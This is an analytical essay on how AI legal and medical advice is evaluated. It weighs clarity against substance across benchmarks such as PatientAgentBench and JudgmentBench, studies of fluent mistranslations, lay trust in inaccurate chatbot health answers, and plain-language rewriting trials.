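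*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon, ties clarity more closely to what a patient needs to know. An AI agent talks to a simulated patient and can book appointments, request prescriptions and look up records. Two LLM judges score each conversation from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, including clinical safety and conversational quality, with 3 as the pass mark. Conversational quality gets a 1 if the agent's replies are consistently so wordy that they obscure key information, and a 2 if important information is frequently "buried in unnecessary detail". An agent can therefore fail on this dimension even if its replies contain the right advice.

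Some agents did fail in this way. Qwen3-Next-80B fell short in nearly a third of its 1,200 conversations, largely because it buried medical guidance under stock reassurance such as "You've got this". A mark for warmth or fluency might have rewarded these smooth, friendly sentences. The strongest models rarely had the problem, and GPT-5.5 never scored below 4 for conversational quality.

Vatanparvar and colleagues are less strict in the total, where conversational quality has a weight of 0.9 out of 8.3, or about 11%. This is the lowest of the six weights, because they regard conversational quality as a matter of operational convenience, not clinical risk. A conversation with a 1 for conversational quality and a 5 for everything else would score 4.57 overall, higher than the best model's average of 4.25. They warn that the total is not a safety gate and recommend inspecting each score separately.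 But if poor conversational quality obscures the advice to call an ambulance, it is a clinical risk, and anyone who looked only at the total would miss the failure.

The dimension also covers tone. Presumptuous sympathy or a habit of asking several questions at once can lower the score to 2, even when the response hides no information. A benchmark that treats clarity as a safety criterion would need to score hidden information separately from tone.

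### Marks for comprehension or marks for polish

Critics object that clarity marks end up rewarding polish, because graders give them to whatever reads well. *LegalEval-Q* lends some support to this objection. An invented example makes it easier to test. Suppose that a tenant has just received eviction papers, and the landlord has offered to talk. Local rules give the tenant five court days, meaning days when the court is open, to file a written response. A chatbot replies:

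> Receiving court papers is stressful, and it is encouraging that your landlord is willing to talk. Many of these disputes end in agreement, and a calm, courteous conversation is often the best place to start. Put any agreement in writing. Negotiations do not, however, suspend the proceedings, and a tenant who fails to file a responsive pleading within five court days of service may face a default judgment.

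This answer is entirely correct and reads well, but many tenants would conclude that they should talk to the landlord, and would not realise that they could lose their home next week. If substance carries 60% of the marks and style 40%, a grader who gives the answer 1.0 for substance and 0.9 for style will score it at 0.96, so the objection holds for this grader.

One reply is to mark comprehension instead of elegance. A researcher could show the answer to 20 tenants and ask what they must do and by when. If only six give the right response, the answer gets 0.3 for comprehension and a total of 0.72. Now consider a blunter version:

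> File a written response at the court within five days, not counting days when it is closed. Do this even if you are talking to your landlord. If you don't, the court can order you out without hearing your side.

If 18 of the 20 understand this version, it scores 0.96. A grader who scored polish might have given it 0.6 for style and 0.84 overall, and so preferred the original.

If readers in a comprehension test only have to report what an answer tells them, "You need not file anything while you are negotiating" would get full marks despite being disastrous advice. It would get none if the researcher counted only readers who know the correct step and deadline. This second method would fix an oddity of the LinksAI rubric, in which clear but wrong answers can earn clarity marks. But it would no longer separate substance from clarity, because a wrong answer would lose marks for both.

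Comprehension tests, like the multiple-choice questions ARPA's evaluators gave readers of machine translations in the 1990s, are also expensive. With 20 readers per answer, testing four models on the 50 LinksAI questions would take 4,000 readings. Specialists can't stand in for the public, because a lawyer already knows what a responsive pleading is, and LLM judges probably have the same problem. A rubric would be cheaper, and could check whether the deadline comes first and whether the answer explains its legal terms. The original answer would fail both checks. But developers could train models to pass such checks without making their answers easier to understand.

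Another reply is to require a minimum of clarity and give no marks for exceeding it. Suppose at least 80% of readers must be able to name the right step and deadline. The original answer fails because only 30% can, and the blunt one passes with 90%. Once an answer passes, only substance counts, so rewriting the blunt version more gracefully would gain nothing. The original would also lose far more than it would if clarity had a modest weight. If comprehension carried 20% of the marks, as clarity does at Linklaters, a comprehension mark of 0.3 would lower its score by only 0.14.

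A minimum does ignore differences in clarity among the answers that pass. If 80% of tenants understand one answer and 95% understand another, the two count as equally clear, although 15 more tenants in 100 might miss the deadline after reading the first. A minimum also achieves little if graders apply it by impression. The original is grammatical, courteous and well organised, and a grader asked only whether it is "readable" would probably pass it. Either reply to the objection therefore requires some measure of comprehension.

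Checking whether an answer meets a minimum standard of clarity is much easier than grading how clear it is, at least when answers differ widely. Twenty readers are enough to tell an answer that 30% of people understand from one that 90% do. A researcher would need nearly 700 readers for each answer to distinguish reliably between 85% and 90%. Few benchmarks have the budget for that, so small differences in clarity marks would often be noise. A minimum is therefore more practical where missing one step can lead to someone losing their home or their health. Giving clarity a share of the marks makes more sense for questions such as how to word a complaint, where a partial misunderstanding does little harm and any gain in clarity makes the answer somewhat better.

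## The case for comparing whole answers instead of weighting parts

Some lawyers and researchers prefer pairwise comparison, in which a grader reads two whole answers and picks the better one, without giving accuracy or clarity a fixed weight. They think an experienced professional can tell which of two pieces of advice is better, and that a list of weighted criteria misses part of what the professional notices.

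*LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) argues that the quality of legal work is a matter of degree and that experts may reasonably disagree about which response is better. The benchmark therefore ranks responses by the preferences of several attorneys. The project's website, LegalBench V2, gives the example of a contract clause that is technically correct but poorly suited to the client's tolerance for risk. A rubric could include a criterion for this only if its author foresaw the problem.

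Fixed weights also assume that a given gain in style always makes up for the same loss of substance. Suppose a grader compares two answers about a child's medicine. One scores 0.1 higher on substance, because it gets the dose right, and 0.5 lower on style. The grader sensibly prefers it, but a weighted sum ranks it higher only if w × 0.1 is greater than (1 − w) × 0.5, where w is the weight on substance. This requires a w above 0.83. The same grader then compares two draft complaints to a landlord and prefers the one that scores 0.3 higher on style and 0.1 lower on substance. This requires a w below 0.75, so no single weight fits both choices. A defender of weights could reply that graders should deduct more than 0.1 for a wrong dose, but then somebody has to decide in advance how much to deduct for every possible error.

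Researchers usually turn many such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer or system a strength, and sets the probability that A beats B at:

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here a and b are the two strengths. If graders prefer A three times out of four, A's strength is about 1.1 higher than B's, because e^1.1 is about 3. Adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change any prediction, so the scale has no point at which advice becomes good enough to follow.

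### JudgmentBench

In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Russell Yang of Stanford Law School called the belief that experts must judge work as a whole "folk wisdom" that needed testing. In a paper of the same name, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on 30 tasks from the legal AI company Harvey, which also supplied expert-written rubrics. The tasks, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation, include redrafting an indemnification clause and listing questions for prospective jurors.

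The researchers generated answers at three intended levels of quality: excellent, good and intermediate. They then recruited 51 practising lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Each lawyer scored three answers, one from each level, with the rubric on one task, then compared three answers in pairs on the next. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments.

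| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Pairs put in the intended order by a single lawyer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Yang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation by pooling all the lawyers' judgments on a task, ranking the three levels and comparing that ranking with the intended one. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and 0 means they are unrelated. The second row uses each lawyer's judgments separately, with tied rubric scores counted as half right, so guessing would give 50%.

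Pooling explains how lawyers who were right only two-thirds of the time produced a nearly perfect ranking. About 17 of them judged each pair of levels on each task. If each has a 67% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. Yang noted in the talk that even lawyers who were right 51% of the time would produce a correlation of 1 if there were enough of them. Comparison can therefore rank systems well when many experts take part, but one lawyer's choice is weak evidence.

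Pooling more rubric scores does not help if the rubric measures something other than answer quality. When two answers were compared on a single criterion, they received the same points about three-quarters of the time. Yang described one rubric that awards points for mentioning particular phrases from a deposition transcript, and a capable model may well mention those phrases in both its excellent and its intermediate answers. The result is strong evidence against using these rubrics to rank these answers, but it does not show that a better rubric would also fail. Yang agreed in the talk that a full test would need the best possible rubrics.

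Yang and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage of comparison. People may find it easier to choose between two things than to score one, or experienced lawyers may recognise qualities that they cannot list. The results by seniority do not fit the second explanation well. If comparison drew on judgment built up over a career, the most senior lawyers would probably do best, but those with 20 years' experience or more put pairs in the intended order only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. However, the most senior group had only seven lawyers, and they may have had good reasons to disagree with the intended order.

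### What the three levels differed in

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Its instructions set the same level for six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. At every level it received the same formatting guide, which required numbered headings, tables and a closing summary, so the answers were meant to differ mostly in substance. Clarity of reasoning, meaning how explicitly an answer sets out its logical steps, is the quality closest to style. Fluency probably varied little, since one model wrote everything.

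Correctness is not one of the six qualities. "Precision" meant engaging with the exact wording of documents, and the instructions did not ask for false statements at the lower levels. JudgmentBench therefore mainly compares thorough advice with thinner advice. It does not show whether lawyers who compare whole answers would reject one that is fluent but wrong.

The six qualities also rose and fell together, so the lawyers did not have to trade one off against another. Yang and colleagues also tested mixed profiles, such as strong analysis with weak precision, and comparison still did better, putting 58% of pairs in the intended order against 45% for the rubric. But OpenAI's GPT-5.4, not lawyers, judged the mixed answers.

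Length complicates the result further, because in 99.3% of the pairs the answer intended to be better was also longer. Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. The lawyers were not simply choosing the longer answer, since that would have matched the intended order far more often than they did. To test the effect of length, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again after the model had rewritten the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one. The lawyers preferred the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

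Yang and colleagues separate the two influences with a simple model:

before = 0.5 + Q + L

after = 0.5 + Q − L

L is the effect of length and Q is the effect of everything else. Solving the equations gives 13.3 percentage points for L and 7.0 for Q, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. This estimate is rough, and everything else could plausibly account for anywhere from 6% to 57%. It also assumes that rewriting changed only length. If the model added useful analysis to fill the space, L includes some of the effect of substance.

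The follow-up comes closer than anything else in JudgmentBench to a conflict between substance and style. The lawyers chose the longer answer slightly more often than the one intended to be better. Some of them may have been right, but it would be unwise to assume that experts who judge whole answers automatically discount length.

GPT-5.4's rubric scores raise a different doubt, about whether the excellent answers were better than the intermediate ones, as intended. GPT-5.4 awarded the excellent answers more points on average (10.3 against 9.4) but also deducted more (3.0 against 1.9), which eliminated their lead. If those deductions were for real mistakes, the excellent answers, which were longer, contained more of them, and the rubric correctly ranked them no higher. This cannot explain the lawyers' rubric scores, which changed little when Yang and colleagues removed the deductions.

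### Law professors and AI answers

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) used pairwise comparison to evaluate short explanations of contract law. Sixteen US professors who taught from the same casebook submitted questions like those students ask in office hours, and each then answered ten of their colleagues' questions. They were to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and avoid research. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM answered the same questions, and NotebookLM could consult the casebook.

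The professors then made 2,918 comparisons without knowing who had written which answer, each time choosing the one they would rather give a student. Their instructions were to consider clarity, doctrinal accuracy and pedagogical usefulness, but "ultimately go with your holistic judgment". On average, the AI systems won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors, and every professor chose the AI answer more often than not. The human answers were hasty, so the result is weak evidence of what professors could write with more time.

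Salinas and colleagues also tested whether the professors were responding to style. They measured seven features of the wording, including length, organisation, confidence of tone and reading ease, and used the differences between the two answers to predict which one each professor would choose. Longer answers won more often, while answers that scored as easier to read won less often, even though the answers were meant for first-year students. The AI answers won more often than the features predicted, so the features explain only part of the preference for them, and Salinas and colleagues do not estimate what percentage.

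They take the unexplained part as a sign that the AI answers had better content, which is plausible, but there are other possibilities. A reading-ease formula uses only syllable counts and sentence lengths, so it cannot detect a graceful transition or a well-chosen example. Some of the unexplained preference could therefore be for style that nobody measured. Some of the preference for longer answers could also be for their extra substance.

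Salinas and colleagues argue that the professors were applying a shared professional standard, because they agreed with each other more often than the minimum mathematically possible given how often the AI won. Pairs of professors who judged the same two answers agreed about 77% of the time on policy questions, 68% on cases and statutes, and 65% on doctrine and hypotheticals. But two professors choosing at random, each with a 76% chance of picking Gemini, would agree about 63% of the time. The evidence of a shared standard is therefore fairly good for policy questions but thin for hypotheticals, even though applying law to new facts should depend heavily on lawyers' judgment.

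To rank more AI systems, the researchers replaced the professors with an LLM judge, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which matched the majority of professors about as often as the best-aligned professor did. They told it to weigh accuracy, clarity and usefulness "roughly equally unless one dimension is clearly decisive". This reintroduced weights into a method meant to avoid them, and accuracy counted for only about a third of the total unless the judge treated it as decisive.

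### What a preference hides

A reader who learns only that one answer beat another cannot tell why. Yang and colleagues accept that rubrics, unlike preferences, let people audit each criterion. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, adds that a bare preference provides no feedback and no grade independent of the other answers. German examination law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for their grades. A hospital choosing a chatbot has no such legal right, but needs to know whether the winner was more accurate or only more polished.

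Graders who compare whole answers still weigh their qualities, but they don't state the weights. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 LLM judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes. Some judges agreed about the attributes of two responses but picked different winners. Two people could likewise agree that one answer about honey is correct and the other is better written, but prefer different answers. With a rubric, they could at least see that they disagreed about weights.

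The more serious objection is that comparison can miss a fatal error. If both answers recommend honey for a baby, one of them still wins. Even when graders notice such errors, the win rate doesn't show how serious they were. A chatbot that gives a better answer than its rival to 95 questions out of 100, but potentially lethal advice on the other five, wins 95% of the comparisons, the same as if it had lost those five for sounding slightly brusque.

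Rubrics do not reliably catch fatal errors either. Nagl describes a study by Karp and colleagues of a Polish exam for the public-procurement appeals board. The examiners had failed three AI-written judgments for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points out of 100. An LLM judge with the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis gave the same judgments 85 to 90. The rubric's advantage is that somebody who suspects a mistake can check the criteria for marks that should not have been given.

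Style can also influence the verdict, as the results on length suggest. Bias from the order of the answers is easy to correct. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), LLM judges chose a system 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, but showing each pair in both orders can balance this out. Swapping the order does not correct a preference for longer or smoother answers. Written criteria may help with length, at least for short answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), LLM judges using rubrics gave almost equal average scores to two groups of answers, although the answers in one group were more than twice as long. However, rubric marks are prone to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others.

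### Harm flags and hybrid methods

Evaluators can address the objection about fatal errors by asking a separate question about harm. Salinas and colleagues let the professors flag one or both answers as poor enough to hinder a student's learning. The average flag rate was 3.53% for AI answers and 12.06% for professors' answers, with individual professors ranging from 1.00% to 39.75%. Because both answers in a pair can be flagged, an answer can win the comparison and still be recorded as unacceptable.

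These particular flags would make a poor safety check for advice. Professors could flag an answer for being confusing as well as for being wrong, so the rates don't measure errors alone. Flagging was also optional, and comparisons averaged about 45 seconds when the researchers tried out the task. In that time, a professor could notice a misstatement of familiar doctrine but could hardly discover that a cited case does not exist.

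Averaging also weakens warnings. Salinas and colleagues calculate an answer's harm rate as the share of its judges who flagged it. If eight people judge an answer about a drug and only one notices that the dose is lethal, the rate is 12.5%, the same as if one had overreacted to a clumsy sentence. For high-stakes advice, a single flag should prompt somebody to check the answer.

Another reply is to base the comparison on a rubric. For *LegalRewardBench* (2026), legal annotators wrote criteria for each question, and the researchers used automatic scoring to find pairs in which one answer scored at least 10% higher. Annotators then checked each preference against the rubric. The rubric makes the preferences easier to audit, but it removes much of the reason for comparing whole answers, because a quality missing from the rubric is unlikely to affect the result.

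Graders could instead compare whole answers while consulting the rubric. Nagl reports that when Cope and colleagues had GPT-5 grade four US law exams with the professor's rubric, comparing answers in pairs worked no better than scoring them one at a time. Nagl objects only to the usual way of running comparisons, and nobody has yet tested having graders compare answers with fixed examples and give a reason for each criterion. For now, Nagl considers pairwise comparison better suited to leaderboards than to exams. That fits Yang's advice that a law firm choosing between AI tools should collect its own lawyers' preferences. Those lawyers can check the chosen tool's answers, but a member of the public needs to know whether the best available answer is safe.

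Yang and colleagues also suggest deriving rubrics from experts' comparisons. Researchers would collect the choices first and then work out which qualities best predict them, much as Salinas and colleagues did with their seven features. This could reveal criteria that experts use but would not have thought to write down, and how much weight they give each one, but it could also reveal habits that a benchmark should not copy. A rubric derived from the professors' choices would reward length and penalise readability, and someone would still have to decide whether advice for tenants or patients should be marked that way.

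## What readers do with fluent errors and with correct advice

People who distrust fluent writing assume that readers cannot tell when well-written advice is wrong, while those who want to give credit for clarity assume that the people who need correct advice often fail to benefit from it. Researchers have tested both assumptions, but they have seldom varied the writing while keeping the advice the same.

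### Fluent mistranslations

Some of the earliest evidence comes from machine translation, where readers usually cannot check what they are told. Martindale and Carpuat showed 89 American adults five machine-translated news passages, supposedly all from one system. After each passage, participants rated their trust in the system, read a human translation, and rated their trust again. Everyone saw the same good translations except in fourth place, where 29 people saw another good one, 32 saw a clumsy one that was meant to be adequate, and 28 saw a fluent one with the wrong meaning.

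In Martindale and Carpuat's study, the clumsy passage lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, while the misleading passage had no significant effect compared with another good translation. The researchers had expected the misleading passage to lower trust the most, because participants would discover that it had fooled them. Trust in the misleading passage itself rose slightly, from 3.00 to 3.11, after participants read the correct version, though that could easily be chance.

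The clumsy passage may have lost participants' trust because of lost meaning rather than its grammar. Its adequacy was fairly low, and half of the participants who had understood every other passage chose the wrong one of two summaries, which is no better than guessing. Martindale and Carpuat also didn't check whether people who saw the misleading passage noticed that the human translation contradicted it.

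*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the first problem by using clumsy translations that did not affect the reader's decision. In the study, 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington helped a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. For each of four messages, visitors saw the Spanish and an English translation, chose which of two pictures showed the place described, and learned whether they were right. The second and third translations contained errors. Some visitors got clumsy English, such as "a bristle instrument" for a stringed one, and others got fluent English with the wrong meaning. In one message, the writer had stepped on letters and signs, which pointed to a decorated floor. The fluent mistranslation used "write" instead, which pointed to a wall of sticky notes.

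Visitors who knew some Spanish, nearly four-fifths of the total, noticed the clumsy translations but not the inaccurate ones. Fluent Spanish speakers noticed both, and visitors who knew no Spanish noticed neither, even though the clumsiness was visible in the English. Misleading translations led people with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often, but the type of error did not significantly affect their confidence.

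Visitors then rated their willingness to use the translator again on a five-point scale. Those who had seen clumsy but harmless translations averaged 2.81, and those whom a mistranslation had sent to the wrong place averaged 2.90. The difference was not significant. Clumsy writing therefore reduced visitors' willingness to use the translator about as much as a mistake that sent them to the wrong place, even though they discovered the mistake at once. Somebody who follows bad legal advice may not discover the mistake for months. However, a wrong turn in a museum exercise does no harm, so visitors had little reason to be careful.

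In *Machine Translation Believability* (Martindale, Duh and Carpuat, 2021), 63 professional translators rated nearly 2,000 machine-translated segments of TED talks. They rated fluency and believability without seeing the source text, then adequacy with it. Believability correlated more strongly with fluency (0.94) than with adequacy (0.73), and about 22% of the inadequate segments were still believable.

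However, the raters did not believe one fluent translation, which read "we need a human body. we should eat it". Readers also consider whether a text makes sense, which protects them from absurd advice but not from plausible mistakes. They would probably accept advice to give a baby honey for a cough, because honey is a sensible remedy for most other people.

### Wrong medical advice

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested whether lay readers notice poor medical answers. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, where doctors answer questions from the public, and had OpenAI's GPT-3, a model now many generations out of date, answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate. The researchers then ran three experiments with 100 people each. In the first, participants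 who tried to tell AI answers from doctors' answers were right about half the time. In the second, each of the 96 participants whose responses counted rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
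| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

Participants trusted the low-accuracy answers almost as much as the high-accuracy ones, and at least as much as the doctors' answers. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between the three groups.

This is weaker evidence that readers miss errors than it seems, because "low accuracy" did not always mean wrong. An answer got that label if three physicians said "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate and the fourth said "yes". The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians judged AI and doctors' answers without knowing their source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the low-accuracy answers may therefore have been only vague, and people who accepted them were not necessarily accepting dangerous advice.

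The experiment does not isolate fluency either. One doctor's answer, about taping an athlete's fingers, misspells "circulation" and "get", while the AI's answer has no such errors. Shekar and colleagues concluded that they had controlled for differences in language because they found no significant differences in length, sentiment or reading ease. But those measures do not detect typing errors or garbled sentences, and participants found the AI answers easier to understand whether or not they were accurate. Comparing the accurate AI answers with the inaccurate ones is more informative because the same model wrote both, and trust in the two groups differed by only 0.2 points.

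Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found a much larger difference. They showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges about chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child's fever. An AI tool wrote the exchanges, and the researchers labelled ten of the chatbot's answers accurate and five inaccurate without asking a clinician to check. Inaccurate advice lowered trust by about two points on a seven-point scale. Even so, 11% to 36% of participants believed each inaccurate answer.

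The results probably differ because some errors are much easier for a layperson to notice. Only 11% believed an answer that made the absurd generalisation that heartburn is "never dangerous" and told the user to ignore it. But 36% believed the ordinary but wrong explanation that a headache with visual disturbance was probably due to eye strain or dehydration, and that rest and water would help.

Denecke and Gabarron also varied whether the chatbot sounded confident or tentative, but participants hardly noticed the difference. When they rated how confident the chatbot sounded, the five inaccurate answers averaged between 3.92 and 4.27 and the ten accurate ones between 4.82 and 5.84, whatever tone the researchers had intended. Perhaps participants heard some advice as more confident because they thought it was good.

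Participants were also more willing to follow the two tentative wrong answers (3.71 and 3.75) than the three confident ones (2.44 to 2.87), the opposite of what people worried about confident chatbots would expect. However, the tentative answers were about chest pain and headaches, while the confident ones were about rashes, heartburn and fever, and everyone saw the exchanges in the same order. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of tone from the effects of topic and order.

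*Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, a randomised study of August 2026, provides better evidence that presentation affects trust. Participants rated the AI-simplified version of the report higher for tone and trust, without knowing that an AI had simplified it. The researchers warn that people may trust a simpler text because it is easier to process rather than because it is more reliable. The AI also added explanations, so style alone may not account for the extra trust. The study measured trust in a radiology report, so it does not show whether people would act on wrong advice more often if it were better written.

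Lay ratings may also miss differences that experts can see. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to medical questions. The physicians' scores differed clearly between chatbots, but the laypeople rated them all favourably. Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. The groups were very small, but a developer relying on lay ratings like these would learn little about which chatbot gave better advice.

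Outside experiments, few people seem to check AI advice. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. About 19% of these users had cross-checked the information and 48% had followed it. Both figures were lower than for search engines and health websites.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, covers 13 studies that separated the effects of correct and incorrect AI advice on clinicians. Incorrect advice often worsened their diagnoses. Experts were less likely to follow it, but still sometimes did. Clinicians can also reject good advice. In NOHARM, a study of harm from AI medical advice, physicians left out useful AI recommendations.

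### How correct advice gets lost

The best evidence on whether correct advice reaches the public is a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, recruited 1,298 adults in Britain. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that might be relevant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they normally would at home. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice.

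When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. According to heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, 47% of the people without a chatbot named a relevant condition, significantly more than in any chatbot group. All the groups chose the right course of action about 43% of the time.

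The conversations show where the correct conditions were lost.

| A relevant condition was named by | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, about 26 percentage points were lost before the model had named any relevant condition, and at least 34 more afterwards. These losses have different causes, only some of which involve how clearly the model writes.

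Much of the first loss came from what participants typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant supplied more later, sometimes in response to a question from the chatbot. When symptoms are missing, a chatbot can ask about them, but writing better sentences won't help. Stanford's criteria for legal answers include asking about missing facts, and the trial suggests that scoring should reward this. To test for it, a benchmark has to leave out some of the facts in at least some cases.

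The second loss looks more like a failure of explanation, since the right condition had appeared on the screen, though usually alongside wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were relevant, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. A grader could deduct marks for substance, because most of the suggestions were wrong, or for clarity, because the model did not make the most important one stand out.

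Some of the advice was wrong. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received advice from the model to lie down in a dark room, and the other received advice to seek emergency care.

In this trial, communication looks like the bigger problem if one counts conditions named, but accuracy does if one counts actions chosen, which matter more to a patient deciding whether to call an ambulance. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the correct action only 56.3% of the time, so perfect communication would still have left about 44% of people with the wrong advice. Communication with users accounted for a further loss of at least 12 percentage points.

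Bean and colleagues did not vary how the chatbots wrote, so they could not measure how many people clearer answers would have helped. Participants were also imagining their symptoms, and the pain or fear of a real patient might lead to more or less careful reading. The scenarios involved common conditions that many people could recognise or look up, and chatbots might help more with rare ones.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients, which would be a less expensive way to measure comprehension. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, much better than real people. Their scores also did not predict which scenarios people would find hardest to diagnose. Newer models may imitate patients better, but a developer would need to compare them with real readers before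 relying on them.

### Evidence from newer systems

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Later work has mostly tested models without users, and nobody seems to have repeated the trial with current models and members of the public. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, a paper from August 2026, still relies on the trial's results for evidence about public use.

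*Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, running each case ten times per model. The best model, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall. The study appeared in February 2026, so it is weak evidence about the models available by the end of the year, but it is still a reason not to assume that improvement on other tasks carries over to advice about when to see a doctor.

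ChatGPT Health, a product designed for health questions, has also misjudged urgency. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. Clearer writing would only have made the wrong advice easier to follow. But marks for clarity might catch another problem that *CARE-Bench* describes, in which a model asked about dizziness gave relevant medical information without making clear what the user should do.

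A chatbot can gather some of the missing information by interviewing the patient, as a doctor would. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an older study in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history alone in 66 of 80 cases. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Google's chatbot interviewed 98 patients at a Boston clinic up to five days before their appointments. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), but they corrected or added to as many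 as six of them. The study had no comparison group and the patients already had doctor's appointments, so it cannot show what patients would do with only the chatbot's advice.

*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises a more encouraging study by Cotte and colleagues, in which people who used an AI platform to assess their symptoms became less uncertain and made more appropriate use of healthcare. The platform was designed for symptom assessment, and a general chatbot that relies on users to volunteer their symptoms may not work as well.

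### What plain-language rewriting achieves

Trials of rewritten documents come closer to isolating the effect of clarity, because the researchers try to keep the content the same. The largest, Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), randomly assigned 4,563 people to read original or simplified texts on subjects including law, finance and biomedicine. A language model wrote the simplified versions, with instructions to lose as little information as possible. People who read them scored 3.9 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions and found the texts somewhat easier.

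A gain of 3.9 points can matter as much as removing errors from a system that is already accurate. If advice is right 95% of the time and 60% of readers understand it, removing every error would help 3 more readers in every 100 learn the right thing to do, while raising understanding by 3.9 points would help about 3.7 more. The comparison is rough because quiz marks are not the same as the proportion of readers who understand a piece of advice.

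The gain can be much larger when the original is very hard to read. *Challenges of using generative artificial intelligence for diabetes patient education* (2026) cites a study in which researchers lowered the reading level of leaflets on diabetic foot care from US eleventh grade to sixth grade. The share of students who could understand the leaflets without help rose from under 20% to over 60%.

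Rewriting adds little when the important information is already plain. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, published in September 2026, describes two studies, one with the general public and one with healthcare students. In both, readers understood an AI-rewritten hospital letter better overall but were no better at finding the follow-up appointment date, which both versions stated explicitly. This supports requiring answers to state the essential action clearly and giving little credit for further improvements. These were quasi-experiments, so differences between the groups of readers might explain some of the improvement.

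Simpler text can also leave out important information. The diabetes paper found a trade-off between readability and completeness in AI-written leaflets, so a high readability score might partly reflect missing advice. *Why We Need Patients and Community at the Center*, a commentary from May 2026, warns that readability is a narrow measure and should not be the only test of plain language.

These trials show that clearer writing helps people understand correct information, but they do not test what happens when the information is wrong. Researchers could test this by randomly showing people one of the four honey answers and asking what they would do. If fluency raised the proportion who followed the advice from 40% to 50%, a trial would need about 390 readers per answer to detect it reliably, or roughly 1,560 in total, which is not many more than Bean and colleagues recruited. Testing whether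 fluency has a different effect on right and wrong advice would take several times as many people. Researchers would also have to use hypothetical babies and correct the dangerous advice afterwards, so the trial would measure what parents say they would do rather than what they do when their own child is coughing.

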